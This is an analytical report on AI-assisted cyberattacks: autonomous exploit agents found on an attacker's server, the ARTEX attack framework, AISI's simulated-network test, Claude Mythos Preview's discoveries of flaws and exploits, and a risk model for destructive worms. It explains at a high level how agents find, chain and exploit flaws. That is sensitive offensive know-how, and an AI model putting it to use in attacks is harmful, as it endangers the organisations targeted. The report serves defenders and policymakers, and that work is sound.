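On 8 September 2026, Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported that Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. This changed when Google Threat Intelligence Group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 16 November. Google's researchers had found a system called exploit_agent on a server that an attacker had left exposed to the internet.

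Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system that compared the code of popular web applications before and after patch announcements, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it. The system connected to several language models, some run locally and others from leading AI companies. Its server also held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for guessing passwords and installing programs that let an attacker keep access. One script removed such programs left by other attackers. Comments in a settings file were in Russian, and one described the system as a pilot. The operator seemed mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

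Google describes this as the first time it has seen attackers automate "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" without a human in the loop. "Discovery" is confusing here because, as NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out, the system worked backwards from fixes that software makers had already published and was not necessarily finding unknown flaws. In this report's terms, exploit_agent automated patch comparison and attacked n-days.

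It is unclear how much damage the system did. NDTV reports that Google gave no number of victims and did not establish that the stolen data on the server came from an exploit the system wrote. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, made a stronger claim in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, saying this was the first example her team had identified of an attacker using language models to automate the whole sequence, including exploitation "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, more cautiously described a system "set up to go from a published security fix to an attempted break-in". The evidence clearly supports Costello's description, but it is still unclear whether the break-ins succeeded because of the AI.

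### The PaperCut campaign

The attacks on PaperCut, an Australian program for managing printers, had a much clearer effect. In August 2026, attackers combined two published flaws in its server software, which together let an outsider run commands without logging in. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports, citing the monitoring company GreyNoise, that a campaign launched four days after disclosure hit hundreds of organisations. The attacker likely used AI to build and test exploits and to list targets. After gaining access to a victim's systems, the attacker took control of its whole Windows network within minutes.

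Accounts of the campaign differ on details. Network Security Magazine's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents to Build and Run Exploits* dates the AI-assisted attacks to September and states as fact that the attackers used language models to work back from the patches. TechRadar says only that they "likely" did, which is the safer reading.

The four days alone do not show that AI made these attackers faster, because attackers began exploiting the BeyondTrust flaw just as quickly in February. The number of victims and the attackers' speed once inside are better evidence of what automation could add. The attackers also combined two public flaws, which shows that an attack chain does not need an unknown one.

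### ARTEX and other attack frameworks

exploit_agent seems to have been one operator's own system, but attackers can also download ready-made ones. Security professionals use penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a system, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Several free programs now let AI agents carry out such tests, and attackers use the same programs without authorisation.

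The best known is ARTEX, which a user called Autumn-27 published on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* describes how it works. The operator chooses the targets and connects the program to a language model. One agent breaks the operation into objectives whose completion it can check. Others plan each step, carry it out with ordinary testing tools and use the results to plan the next. A final agent reports what the attack achieved, with proof. By late November, the security company Infrawatch had counted more than 130 variants.

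On 13 November, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued an alert that attackers had been using the program ARTEX since at least August against financial firms, governments, technology companies and others. The FBI's San Diego office wrote, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. This is what people who worry about known flaws fear. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also reported that criminals with few resources had carried out complex attacks with the program.

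However, some of the users Microsoft has identified are very capable. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) lists six groups that Microsoft had seen adopting ARTEX, including Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that broke into at least eight US telecommunications companies. Groups like this did not need AI to carry out intrusions, so they presumably use it to save time and attack more targets. That is a different danger from giving beginners new abilities.

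Many of the ARTEX attacks do not use a software flaw. One Chinese group tried common passwords against Microsoft 365 accounts. It had more than 151,000 failed logins and went from choosing targets to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In another case, an agent searched GitHub for login credentials that programmers had published by mistake, and within five minutes was taking data from a victim's protected store of keys. Microsoft says ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques and relies on existing tools.

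Other frameworks include CAIRN, PentAGI, CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike AI. TechRadar reports that Google has confirmed attackers used CAIRN and PentAGI against live targets, and that one attacker probed many Asian organisations with a customised PentAGI from August to early October. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google found the frameworks can find and exploit low-complexity flaws and adjust their tactics to the target's responses. This takes much less skill than Mythos Preview showed on the Windows patches.

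Running such systems costs money because the agents call a language model many times. In September, Google described the price of the best models and of computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers. Some attackers avoid the expense by stealing access. Help Net Security reports that in several cases Mandiant handled in 2026, intruders used a victim's cloud account to run AI models. The charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases. Underground shops resell the stolen access. Xiao and colleagues measured a cost of about $2,000 for a Windows exploit, which would already be small for a ransomware group, and a group with stolen access would pay even less.

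### A simulated company network

Experiments on single flaws leave out most of an intrusion. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the network has about 20 machines in four separate parts. The agent starts with no passwords and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do so, it must explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal login details, move from machine to machine and work out how some software functions, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

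AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, as AISI reported later in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

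Neither of AISI's posts says whether any of the 32 steps requires an unknown flaw. The institute designed the network, so its staff presumably know every weakness on the intended route. Some steps involve analysing unfamiliar software, so the model may have to find certain errors itself when it cannot look them up. But an error planted in a test network is not a zero-day in software in real use, so completing the attack does not prove that a model can find one. The test shows that a model can sustain a long intrusion, which would be useful whether the attacker got in through an old flaw, a new one or a stolen password.

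The network was also an easy target. AISI describes it as small and undefended, with the attacker already inside. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore advises organisations to install updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs.

*AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) tested AI systems on a broader set of targets, with 110 flaws in 15 real web applications and 8 simulated company networks containing 156 internal machines. The flaws included zero-days, n-days and artificial errors. It concludes that current systems are "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers", although they could detect and exploit flaws and extend a break-in to more machines. Because of its date, the study does not cover the newest models.

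### Faster attacks with old methods

When the November report came out, John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said attackers were mostly pursuing "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale" rather than using groundbreaking methods, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. In September, he had similarly told ITPro, in *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, that agents would create a "scaled, faster adversary".

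The cases above fit this view. exploit_agent started from patches, the PaperCut attackers used two published flaws, and the ARTEX campaigns that Microsoft described relied heavily on passwords and exposed keys. Hultquist allowed for exceptions by saying "for the most part", and one is the zero-day that Google linked to criminals' use of AI in May. He also concluded that defenders must use AI agents too. Google sells such agents, which is a reason to be careful with his recommendation. It is not much reason to doubt his description, because a company selling protection might be more tempted to exaggerate how new the attacks are.

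In the same November report, Google predicted sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months (between February and May 2027). Infosecurity Magazine's headline gives only the earlier date. The forecast is compatible with Hultquist's statement about which weaknesses attackers choose, because a system could run without human help and still attack only n-days, as exploit_agent apparently did.

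For now, the frameworks are easy to notice. Google says that they "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre agreed on 24 November, according to Help Net Security, saying that such tools generate heavy traffic and interact with almost everything they find. Attackers who use ARTEX can change their internet address and other simple identifiers, but the tool's bursts of requests, rapid retries and sudden jumps between stages of an attack still stand out in a victim's logs. Google and the centre both expect later tools to be harder to notice.

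The noise an attack makes helps defenders only if they can react in time. An agent that needs five minutes to reach a company's stored keys may finish before anyone reads the alert. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* relays secondhand a case from the security firm Barracuda in which an attack began with one unused cloud key and spread to about ten cloud accounts over 44 hours before anyone detected it.

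The noise also affects which attacks get reported. Google found exploit_agent because its operator had left a server open, and investigators recognise ARTEX partly by the traces it leaves. Like the counts of exploited zero-days, these reports include only detected attacks, so they could easily miss careful attackers who use AI to find unknown flaws. Hultquist's statement is therefore well supported for the attacks defenders have caught, but less so for those they have missed.

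## How AI finds unknown flaws and builds exploits for them

Finding a serious flaw without a patch to start from was long a job for specialists. By April 2026, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Claude Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a machine remotely, left it running overnight, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. The anecdote comes from the company's technical account of the model, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The task combined several kinds of work, and AI models are much better at some than at others.

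### From an error to an attack chain

In the invented file-exchange program, finding the flaw means noticing that the upload feature never checks the length of one field. The flaw is still only a suspicion, since another part of the program might reject long fields before they reach the upload feature. As with a published flaw, the attacker must then confirm it with an input that triggers the error, and write an exploit that uses the error to take control of the server. If the server's defences prevent one flaw from giving control, the attacker has to find others and chain them together.

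Memory errors are the easiest to prove. In languages such as C, a program can read or write memory it should not touch, and a testing tool can detect when it does. The older model Claude Opus 4.6 found 112 errors of this kind in Firefox, and according to Carlini and colleagues every one was real. Logic errors are harder, because the program runs as written and the mistake is in what it was written to do. For example, a login page that admits anyone who skips the second step will not crash, so a person or a model has to understand what the page is for to recognise the error.

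The Linux kernel can load itself at a random place in memory each time the computer starts, so an attacker whose flaw allows overwriting that memory does not know where to write. A second flaw that only allows reading memory can reveal the location. Neither flaw is much use alone, so attackers need to chain them. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview chained two, three or four Linux flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

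### How an agent searches

The researchers put a program and its source code in a closed environment without internet access and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The agent reads the code, guesses where an error might be, and runs the program to test the guess. It repeats this until it gives up or can write a report with a demonstration of the flaw. To keep hundreds of agents from finding the same error, the researchers assign each one a different file. They start with the files the model rated most likely to contain flaws, such as those that process data from the internet. A final agent reads the reports and discards errors that are real but trivial.

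A thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. The full $20,000 is therefore a better estimate of the cost of finding a serious flaw in well-checked software, though it is still less than a specialist would earn in a few months.

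The agents fail most often at building the exploit. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit because the kernel has several layers of defence. It also found a memory error in a program that keeps different customers' virtual machines apart on a shared computer, but could not exploit it. People sometimes helped finish an exploit. For several web browsers, the model found the first flaws and combined them by itself, and researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more severe. One result was a web page that could write to the kernel of a visitor's operating system.

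Automated searches for flaws are older than language models. Fuzzing, which feeds a program millions of random inputs and checks for crashes, has long been a standard method, and in 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest in which machines attacked and repaired software without human help. Language models added the ability to read code and reason about its purpose. In November 2024, Google announced that its agent Big Sleep had found an unknown memory flaw in the database program SQLite before the faulty version reached an official release. DARPA then used language models in its AI Cyber Challenge, whose final was in August 2025. The competing systems had to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs, and they also found 18 real ones. Google still runs Big Sleep and pairs it with a second agent, CodeMender, that writes the fixes.

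### Claude Mythos Preview's findings

Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on unknown flaws because a model that exploits a published flaw may simply reproduce the answer from its training data. When they asked it to exploit some older Linux flaws, it did refer in a few cases to exploits that other people had published. Using flaws that nobody has described rules out this kind of copying, although the model can still have learned from thousands of similar flaws, as human specialists do.

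The oldest finding is the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security and often used in firewalls. Two small errors, each harmless in normal use, together let an outsider crash the system by sending a message that makes it treat two contradictory conditions as true. An attacker could do no more than crash the system, but repeated crashes could bring down a company's network. The flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, was more dangerous because for 17 years it had let anyone on the internet take complete control of certain file servers. Mythos Preview found it and wrote the exploit in several hours, without human help after the first request. Researchers at an outside company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but they had to guide the model.

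The Firefox test compares the two models more directly. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript, and Mozilla had fixed them in the next version. When the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for these flaws, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 attempts, some of them on the same flaws, and gained partial control in another 29. The test used a stripped-down copy of the browser without its sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked page away from the rest of the computer. Since Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws, the test compares the models' ability to write exploits, not their ability to discover flaws.

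Anthropic found a similar gap when it ran its models on two later benchmarks, which outsiders had built with some help from the company. Cheng and colleagues describe one that Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built from 41 patched flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could run its own code with the standard tools, which it did for 21 of the flaws. One other model did so for two, using a proprietary set-up. The other benchmark, *ExploitGym*, shows that a model trying to exploit one flaw can evidently come across others. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times with the flaw it had been given and got in another 69 times by some other route. Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times and got in by other routes 21 times.

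### How many findings were real

In April, Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of severe flaws. By then, specialists working for the company had checked 198 reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from this sample that the model had found more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

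Reviewers agreed with the model's severity ratings less often in a larger sample. According to Anthropic, by 22 May six outside firms and, in a few cases, its own staff had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model had reported in open-source software and rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. At April's rate of agreement, nearly nine in ten would have been confirmed as high or critical. The model was therefore much better at identifying real flaws than at judging their severity.

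Anthropic also keeps a public dashboard of its findings in open-source software. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, recorded the dashboard's counts of reported and patched flaws in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the counts for November. The May candidates came only from Mythos Preview, while the November candidates came from several Claude models.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
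|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 6,009 (94%). According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), "confirmed" includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported findings to the maintainers without an outside check, and in November it lowered three of its totals after noticing that many reports were duplicates.

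The small number of patches made some people suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the data "fishy" in June and objected that the company was withholding details and asking for trust. Anthropic does publish a digital fingerprint of each finding, which will let anyone check later that nobody has altered the report. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the fingerprint proves nothing about the report's contents until the company releases the report.

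In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get, some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were volunteers with more reports than they could handle. A few had asked the company to slow down. The first reason no longer explains much, because the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May were far past 90 days by November. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, they would cover only about 40% of them. Duplicates among the early reports would raise that share, but hardly enough to eliminate the backlog. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing receipts* likewise counts only 202 fixed findings about five months into the project, and attributes the delay to the human work of checking, coordinating and fixing.

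Software makers with paid security teams have done better. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview, compared with 22 found by Opus 4.6 for Firefox 148. This is better evidence than the dashboard because Mozilla's developers examined the flaws and changed the code, although Mozilla had worked with Anthropic on both searches.

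By contrast, a scan of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, found only one low-severity flaw. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, had expected a long list, and other AI tools had previously found a dozen or more flaws. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester, points out that curl does far less than a browser and that people and AI tools have examined it more thoroughly than almost any other open-source program. The number of flaws a model finds depends on how many are left to find, so neither Firefox nor curl alone is a good measure of the model.

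### What small models can find

The most widely cited sceptical argument comes from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the code containing two of Anthropic's showcase flaws to eight cheap models, most of which anyone can download. All eight detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments). The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model worked out the whole error, another worked out part of it, and a third declared the code robust. Fort concludes that an AI company's advantage lies in the system around the model, which chooses the code to examine and checks the results.

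Fort gave these models a great deal of help. He had already picked out the right function from an entire operating system, and his question about the OpenBSD code mentioned the kind of arithmetic that was at fault. After a reader, Chase Brower, said that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function, Fort ran his own test and published results for six models that each examined the function three times. Only one correctly called the code safe every time, and three called it vulnerable every time. A model that reports a flaw whether or not one exists has not really found anything, so the result of eight out of eight is much weaker than it looks.

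Other researchers gave the models less help and got conflicting results. The security company Semgrep gave Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and other models the files containing the two flaws, along with tools similar to those Mythos Preview had used. According to the penetration tester's essay, none of the models found either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function. AISLE's *System Over Model*, however, reports that a simple scanning program repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw using small models that had not been told where to look, and that FreeBSD's maintainers also confirmed some new errors. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran AISLE's program on about 50 files with two downloadable models, and at first both seemed to miss the flaw.

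The sceptics' best evidence is the discovery of flaws that Anthropic had not already described. In *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, a researcher reports finding new zero-days in important software with Opus 4.6, the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. He attributes this mainly to the workflow he built around the models. Anthropic does not dispute that ordinary models can do this. Carlini and colleagues write that the publicly available Opus 4.6 had found high- and critical-severity flaws almost everywhere they looked.

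The two sides are therefore closer than the public argument makes them seem. They agree that many models can find flaws with a good system around them. Fort also accepts that Mythos Preview stands apart in the creative part of exploit writing, in which a model reuses one flaw as a building block for something larger. His own models only described how an exploit might work, and nobody ran their ideas. He expects the gap to narrow once such models have tools. Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. According to the essay, Bruce Schneier, who relied on AISLE's study when he called Mythos Preview marketing hype, advises the company.

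If the sceptics are right, attackers can already find flaws with models that cost almost nothing and run on their own computers, which is bad news for defenders. False alarms would also trouble attackers less than maintainers, who have to read every mistaken report. An attacker can have a machine test each suspected flaw on a private copy of the program and discard the ones that fail.

### Familiar errors, new combinations

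Sceptics also say, correctly, that the flaws Mythos Preview found belong to familiar classes. Carlini and colleagues write that the exploits use well-known techniques, and that only the individual flaws and the ways of combining them are new. People call three different things "novel". A new instance is an undiscovered error of a known type, like the missing length check in the file-exchange program. A new combination joins flaws or techniques in a way that nobody has used before. A new class would be a type of error that specialists have not yet described.

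AI has reportedly found thousands of individual flaws and a smaller number of striking combinations. In one of the V8 tests, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee, one of the benchmark's designers, had privately discussed with another expert, and that the two had quickly dismissed as too complex. The resulting exploit worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known ones depended on chance. There is no comparable example of a new class of flaw. According to Mozilla, an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it saw in Firefox. It doubts that future models will discover kinds of error beyond human understanding, because people design programs like Firefox in parts that other people can reason about, but it says this could change if AI writes code too complicated for anyone to follow.

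A previously unknown flaw is dangerous to the victim even when it belongs to a well-known type. The FreeBSD flaw was a textbook error, but it gave an outsider complete control of a server whose owner had no patch to install.

The class of a flaw matters to people who design general defences. Some languages and operating systems prevent whole types of memory error, including errors that nobody has discovered yet, and this protection works equally well whether a person or a model finds the flaw. If a new class ever appeared, it could get past many of these defences at once, which would make it the most dangerous kind of novelty.

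New combinations of small flaws are a more immediate problem. Maintainers often postpone fixing such flaws because attackers can do little with any one of them, and some defences only make an attack slow and tedious. Carlini and colleagues expect these defences to weaken, since a model can repeat tedious steps thousands of times. They expect hard barriers to remain useful, and the model's failure to exploit Linux remotely supports this. Because small flaws can be combined, a company that has ranked its flaws one at a time may need to reconsider the lowest-ranked ones.

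### A criminal group's zero-day

All the discoveries described so far came from people who wanted to repair software or test models. On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case in which it believed attackers had developed a zero-day exploit with AI. Well-known criminal groups had been planning together to attack many organisations at once, and had a script that exploited an unknown flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. The flaw let them skip two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. Google told the tool's maker, which fixed the flaw.

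Google inferred the use of AI from the script, which contained long explanatory comments like those in teaching material, a tidy textbook layout, and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google says it has "high confidence" that the attackers used a model both to find the flaw and to turn it into an exploit, but does not think the model was its own Gemini.

The case is good evidence that criminals use AI to write exploits for unknown flaws, but only suggestive evidence that they use it to discover them. A made-up score and chatty comments in the script strongly suggest that a model wrote it, but a criminal could have found the flaw by hand or bought it, then asked a model to write the code. Google adds that language models are good at finding this type of flaw. The developer had written an exception that contradicted the tool's own security rule, which a fuzzer would miss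 because nothing crashes. However, people who read code carefully also find such contradictions.

The exploit was also limited because it worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. To use the new flaw, the attackers would first have needed to rely on a much older method, such as stealing login details or tricking people into revealing them.

It is also unclear why the planned attack failed. Google says its discovery may have prevented the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' errors in implementing the exploit were another likely reason. If so, the group had a working way around the second check but could not run the operation properly, much like the WannaCry attackers, whose payment system was faulty.

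The plan for a quick, widespread attack follows from how extortionists make money. They have to tell victims about the break-in to demand payment, which makes it hard to keep a flaw secret for long. John Hultquist of Google says in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* that rapid use is therefore their best option. Spies can use the same flaw quietly for years, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. Criminals who find flaws with AI are thus more likely to be noticed than spies who do, so spies may have started before the criminals in the first publicly known case.

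### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. In 2024 its maintainers learned of an error in how it handles memory, but they found neither a way to exploit it nor a fix, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). On 30 July 2026, researchers at the security company Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools at the PHP Foundation's request. Twelve days later, one of the researchers found that an attacker could exploit the error. By the time of the announcement there were two related flaws, each rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity. Under certain conditions, either could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in.

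Wiz, a security company owned by Google, also used AI to find the problem. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Wiz used its own tool together with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both newer than Mythos Preview. Tom's Hardware credits Wiz with finding one additional flaw, but MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that OpenAI's announcement credits Wiz with independently discovering both flaws.

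AI's main contribution here was the exploit. People had already noticed the underlying error but set it aside because they thought nobody could exploit it. Sagi Tzadik of Wiz told WIRED that no attacker could exploit it, "at least, not a human one". The evidence doesn't establish that, since nobody knows what a determined team without AI would have achieved in the same two weeks. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which relays the WIRED article, says that Calif built its exploits with both AI and human expertise. Ryan Austin, the Calif researcher who made the discovery, warned that no model finds every error "with simple prompts".

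The repair took about two months because it required major changes to PHP's core. During that time the maintainers, OpenAI, and several security companies, cloud companies and government bodies worked on fixes and temporary protections. They planned to publish on 22 October, but details leaked on 20 October and they released the patches a day early.

Some attackers knew of the flaws before the announcement. Amazon's decoy servers, which attract and record attacks, had registered attempts to exploit them about four days earlier, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. Amazon does not know how the attackers learned of the flaws. One of the many people working on the repair may have accidentally revealed something. Attackers may also have found the flaws themselves, which is plausible because at least two teams of defenders had done so within a few months,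 using models available to many other people. In either case, the long repair gave them time, and the same risk applies to the thousands of reported but unpatched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard.

Other attackers began trying to exploit the flaw once it was public. The chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, said it saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes and millions later. Cloudflare had switched on its protection about nine hours before the announcement. The British government took down 32 of its online services, largely as a precaution while staff installed the update.

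These attempts did not necessarily lead to break-ins, however. On 24 October WIRED reported that the PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack. The following Tuesday, CISA added both flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and a researcher recorded attackers running their own code on decoy servers. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, told Information Age that the decoys had given the attackers favourable conditions and that he knew of no confirmed breach of a real organisation. He added that such breaches usually come to light weeks or months later.

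The underlying error stopped being a zero-day by Anthropic's definition in 2024, when PHP's maintainers learned of it, although nobody knew then how to exploit it. A successful attack in the days before the patch would make it a zero-day by Google's definition. Since 21 October it has been an n-day for anyone who has not updated, and attackers can work from the patches and published exploits.

Many servers will remain exposed to these n-day flaws indefinitely because PHP 8.1 and older versions will get no official fix. The flaws go back more than ten years, to PHP 5.4. More than five million internet addresses run some version of PHP, and O'Reilly says that many of them are unmaintained or too old to receive the patch. Their owners must either leave the flaws open or move to a newer version, which may break websites that depend on the old one.

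## Which ability would make a catastrophic attack more likely

AI can already help people exploit both known and unknown flaws, but most flaws of either kind would not let anyone cause a catastrophe. Halstead and Righetti try to identify the ability that would. They estimate that worms would do billions of dollars more damage a year if AI helped many more people write exploits as powerful as EternalBlue. People who worry about unknown flaws can cite this estimate, but it depends less on the flaw being unknown than it first appears to.

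### Elite exploits

Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it needs no action from the victim, lets the attacker run code on the machine remotely, gives at least administrator privileges, and works on more than 10 million systems.

Each condition affects how a worm spreads or how much damage it does. A worm that needs people to click on something spreads slowly, and defenders can warn people not to click. Running code remotely lets the worm copy itself to each new machine and do its damage there. High privileges let it destroy backups as well as files, and make it easier to reach other machines on the same network. The number of vulnerable systems limits how far it can spread.

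EternalBlue met all four conditions by itself. Newer systems confine each program to a sandbox, so attackers would now probably have to chain three or four exploits to get the same result.

Elite exploits appear to be scarce, judging by their prices. Brokers who resell them to governments pay between $1 million and $7 million for one, while a ransomware program comparable to WannaCry's sells for about $1,000. There are perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 professional hackers who work alone. If they could write elite exploits, the supply would be large and the price would collapse.

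Halstead and Righetti also went through Google's list of 287 zero-days that attackers had been caught using. They found four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and five from 2025, all linked to governments or spyware companies. They used an AI model to sort the list, and no one else has checked the result. Since the list contains only zero-days, it can't show how often attackers have used elite exploits for flaws that were already patched.

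The same nine cases show that an elite exploit does not always lead to a catastrophe. In 2021, Chinese state hackers used one to break into Microsoft Exchange email servers at tens of thousands of organisations. Microsoft believed a worm could use the exploit to spread, but no data-destroying worm followed. Attackers used most of the phone exploits on the list to install spyware.

The evidence is weaker that the exploit is much harder to make than the rest of the worm. The NSA's work on EternalBlue took nearly a year, and Halstead and Righetti assume that one to five people did it, which gives roughly 12 to 60 person-months. Their guesses for the rest of WannaCry range from 3 to 25 person-months. These ranges overlap, so WannaCry alone does not show which part was harder to make.

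### How the risk model works

The model divides possible attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the chance that its members could make a data-destroying worm within a year by the chance that at least one of them would be willing to release it. The result, p, is the chance of an attack from that class. The chance of an attack from any class is then

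P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

The expected damage for the year is P times the damage from one worm. Halstead and Righetti count only the first major worm, because it could either prompt defenders to improve their security or inspire imitators.

On one view, attackers become less willing to cause a catastrophe as their skill rises. With about a million hobbyists in the world, at least one would almost certainly release a destructive worm if able to. Criminal groups have more to lose. The Conficker worm of 2008 infected about 10 million machines and drew so much attention that the Ukrainian group behind it never used it for a major attack. A worm would also leave criminals with thousands of small ransoms to negotiate instead of the single large one from a targeted attack. States risk retaliation, and they also risk harming their own side, as Russia did when NotPetya hit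 Russian companies.

The model represents the effect of AI with a hypothetical test result. In this uplift scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers to find flaws and write elite exploits within three months of full-time work. "Moderately skilled" means a professional who works alone and can spend up to $10,000 on an operation. The scenario also assumes that anyone can download the AI and that it has no safeguards.

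The damage from one worm ranges from $10 billion, about what NotPetya cost, to $150 billion, although one part of the analysis uses a range that starts at $1 billion. The upper figure comes from the insurance market Lloyd's, which in 2019 described three hypothetical ransomware worms that spread by email. The mildest encrypts about 30 million computers at 250,000 companies and costs the world $85 billion. The most severe costs $193 billion. These totals roughly match the $100 billion that Halstead and Righetti estimated for worst-case versions of the 2017 worms. But Lloyd's assumes far more infections than WannaCry or NotPetya caused, and a cost of under $3,000 per machine, compared with about $17,000 for NotPetya.

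Halstead and Righetti think these amounts are close to the most a worm could do today. Modern security software looks for suspicious behaviour, such as one machine suddenly contacting thousands of others, so it could slow a worm even if nobody had known about the flaw it used.

### A worked example

The table uses Halstead and Righetti's own median estimates for a scenario with no further progress in AI. The last column is the product of the other three.

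| Attackers | Can write an elite exploit | Can build the rest of the worm | At least one is willing | Chance of an attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Professionals working alone | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Criminal groups and similar teams | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| The most capable states | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

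Together, these give a 4.2% chance of a major worm in a year. The expected damage would be $4.2 billion a year if the worm caused $100 billion in damage, and $420 million a year if it caused $10 billion.

Suppose AI raises the professionals' chance of writing an elite exploit from 0.1% to 25% and changes nothing else. Their chance of carrying out an attack becomes 0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85, or 1.7%, and the total rises to 5.8%. Expected damage grows by about $1.6 billion a year if the worm does $100 billion in damage, and by $160 million a year if it does $10 billion.

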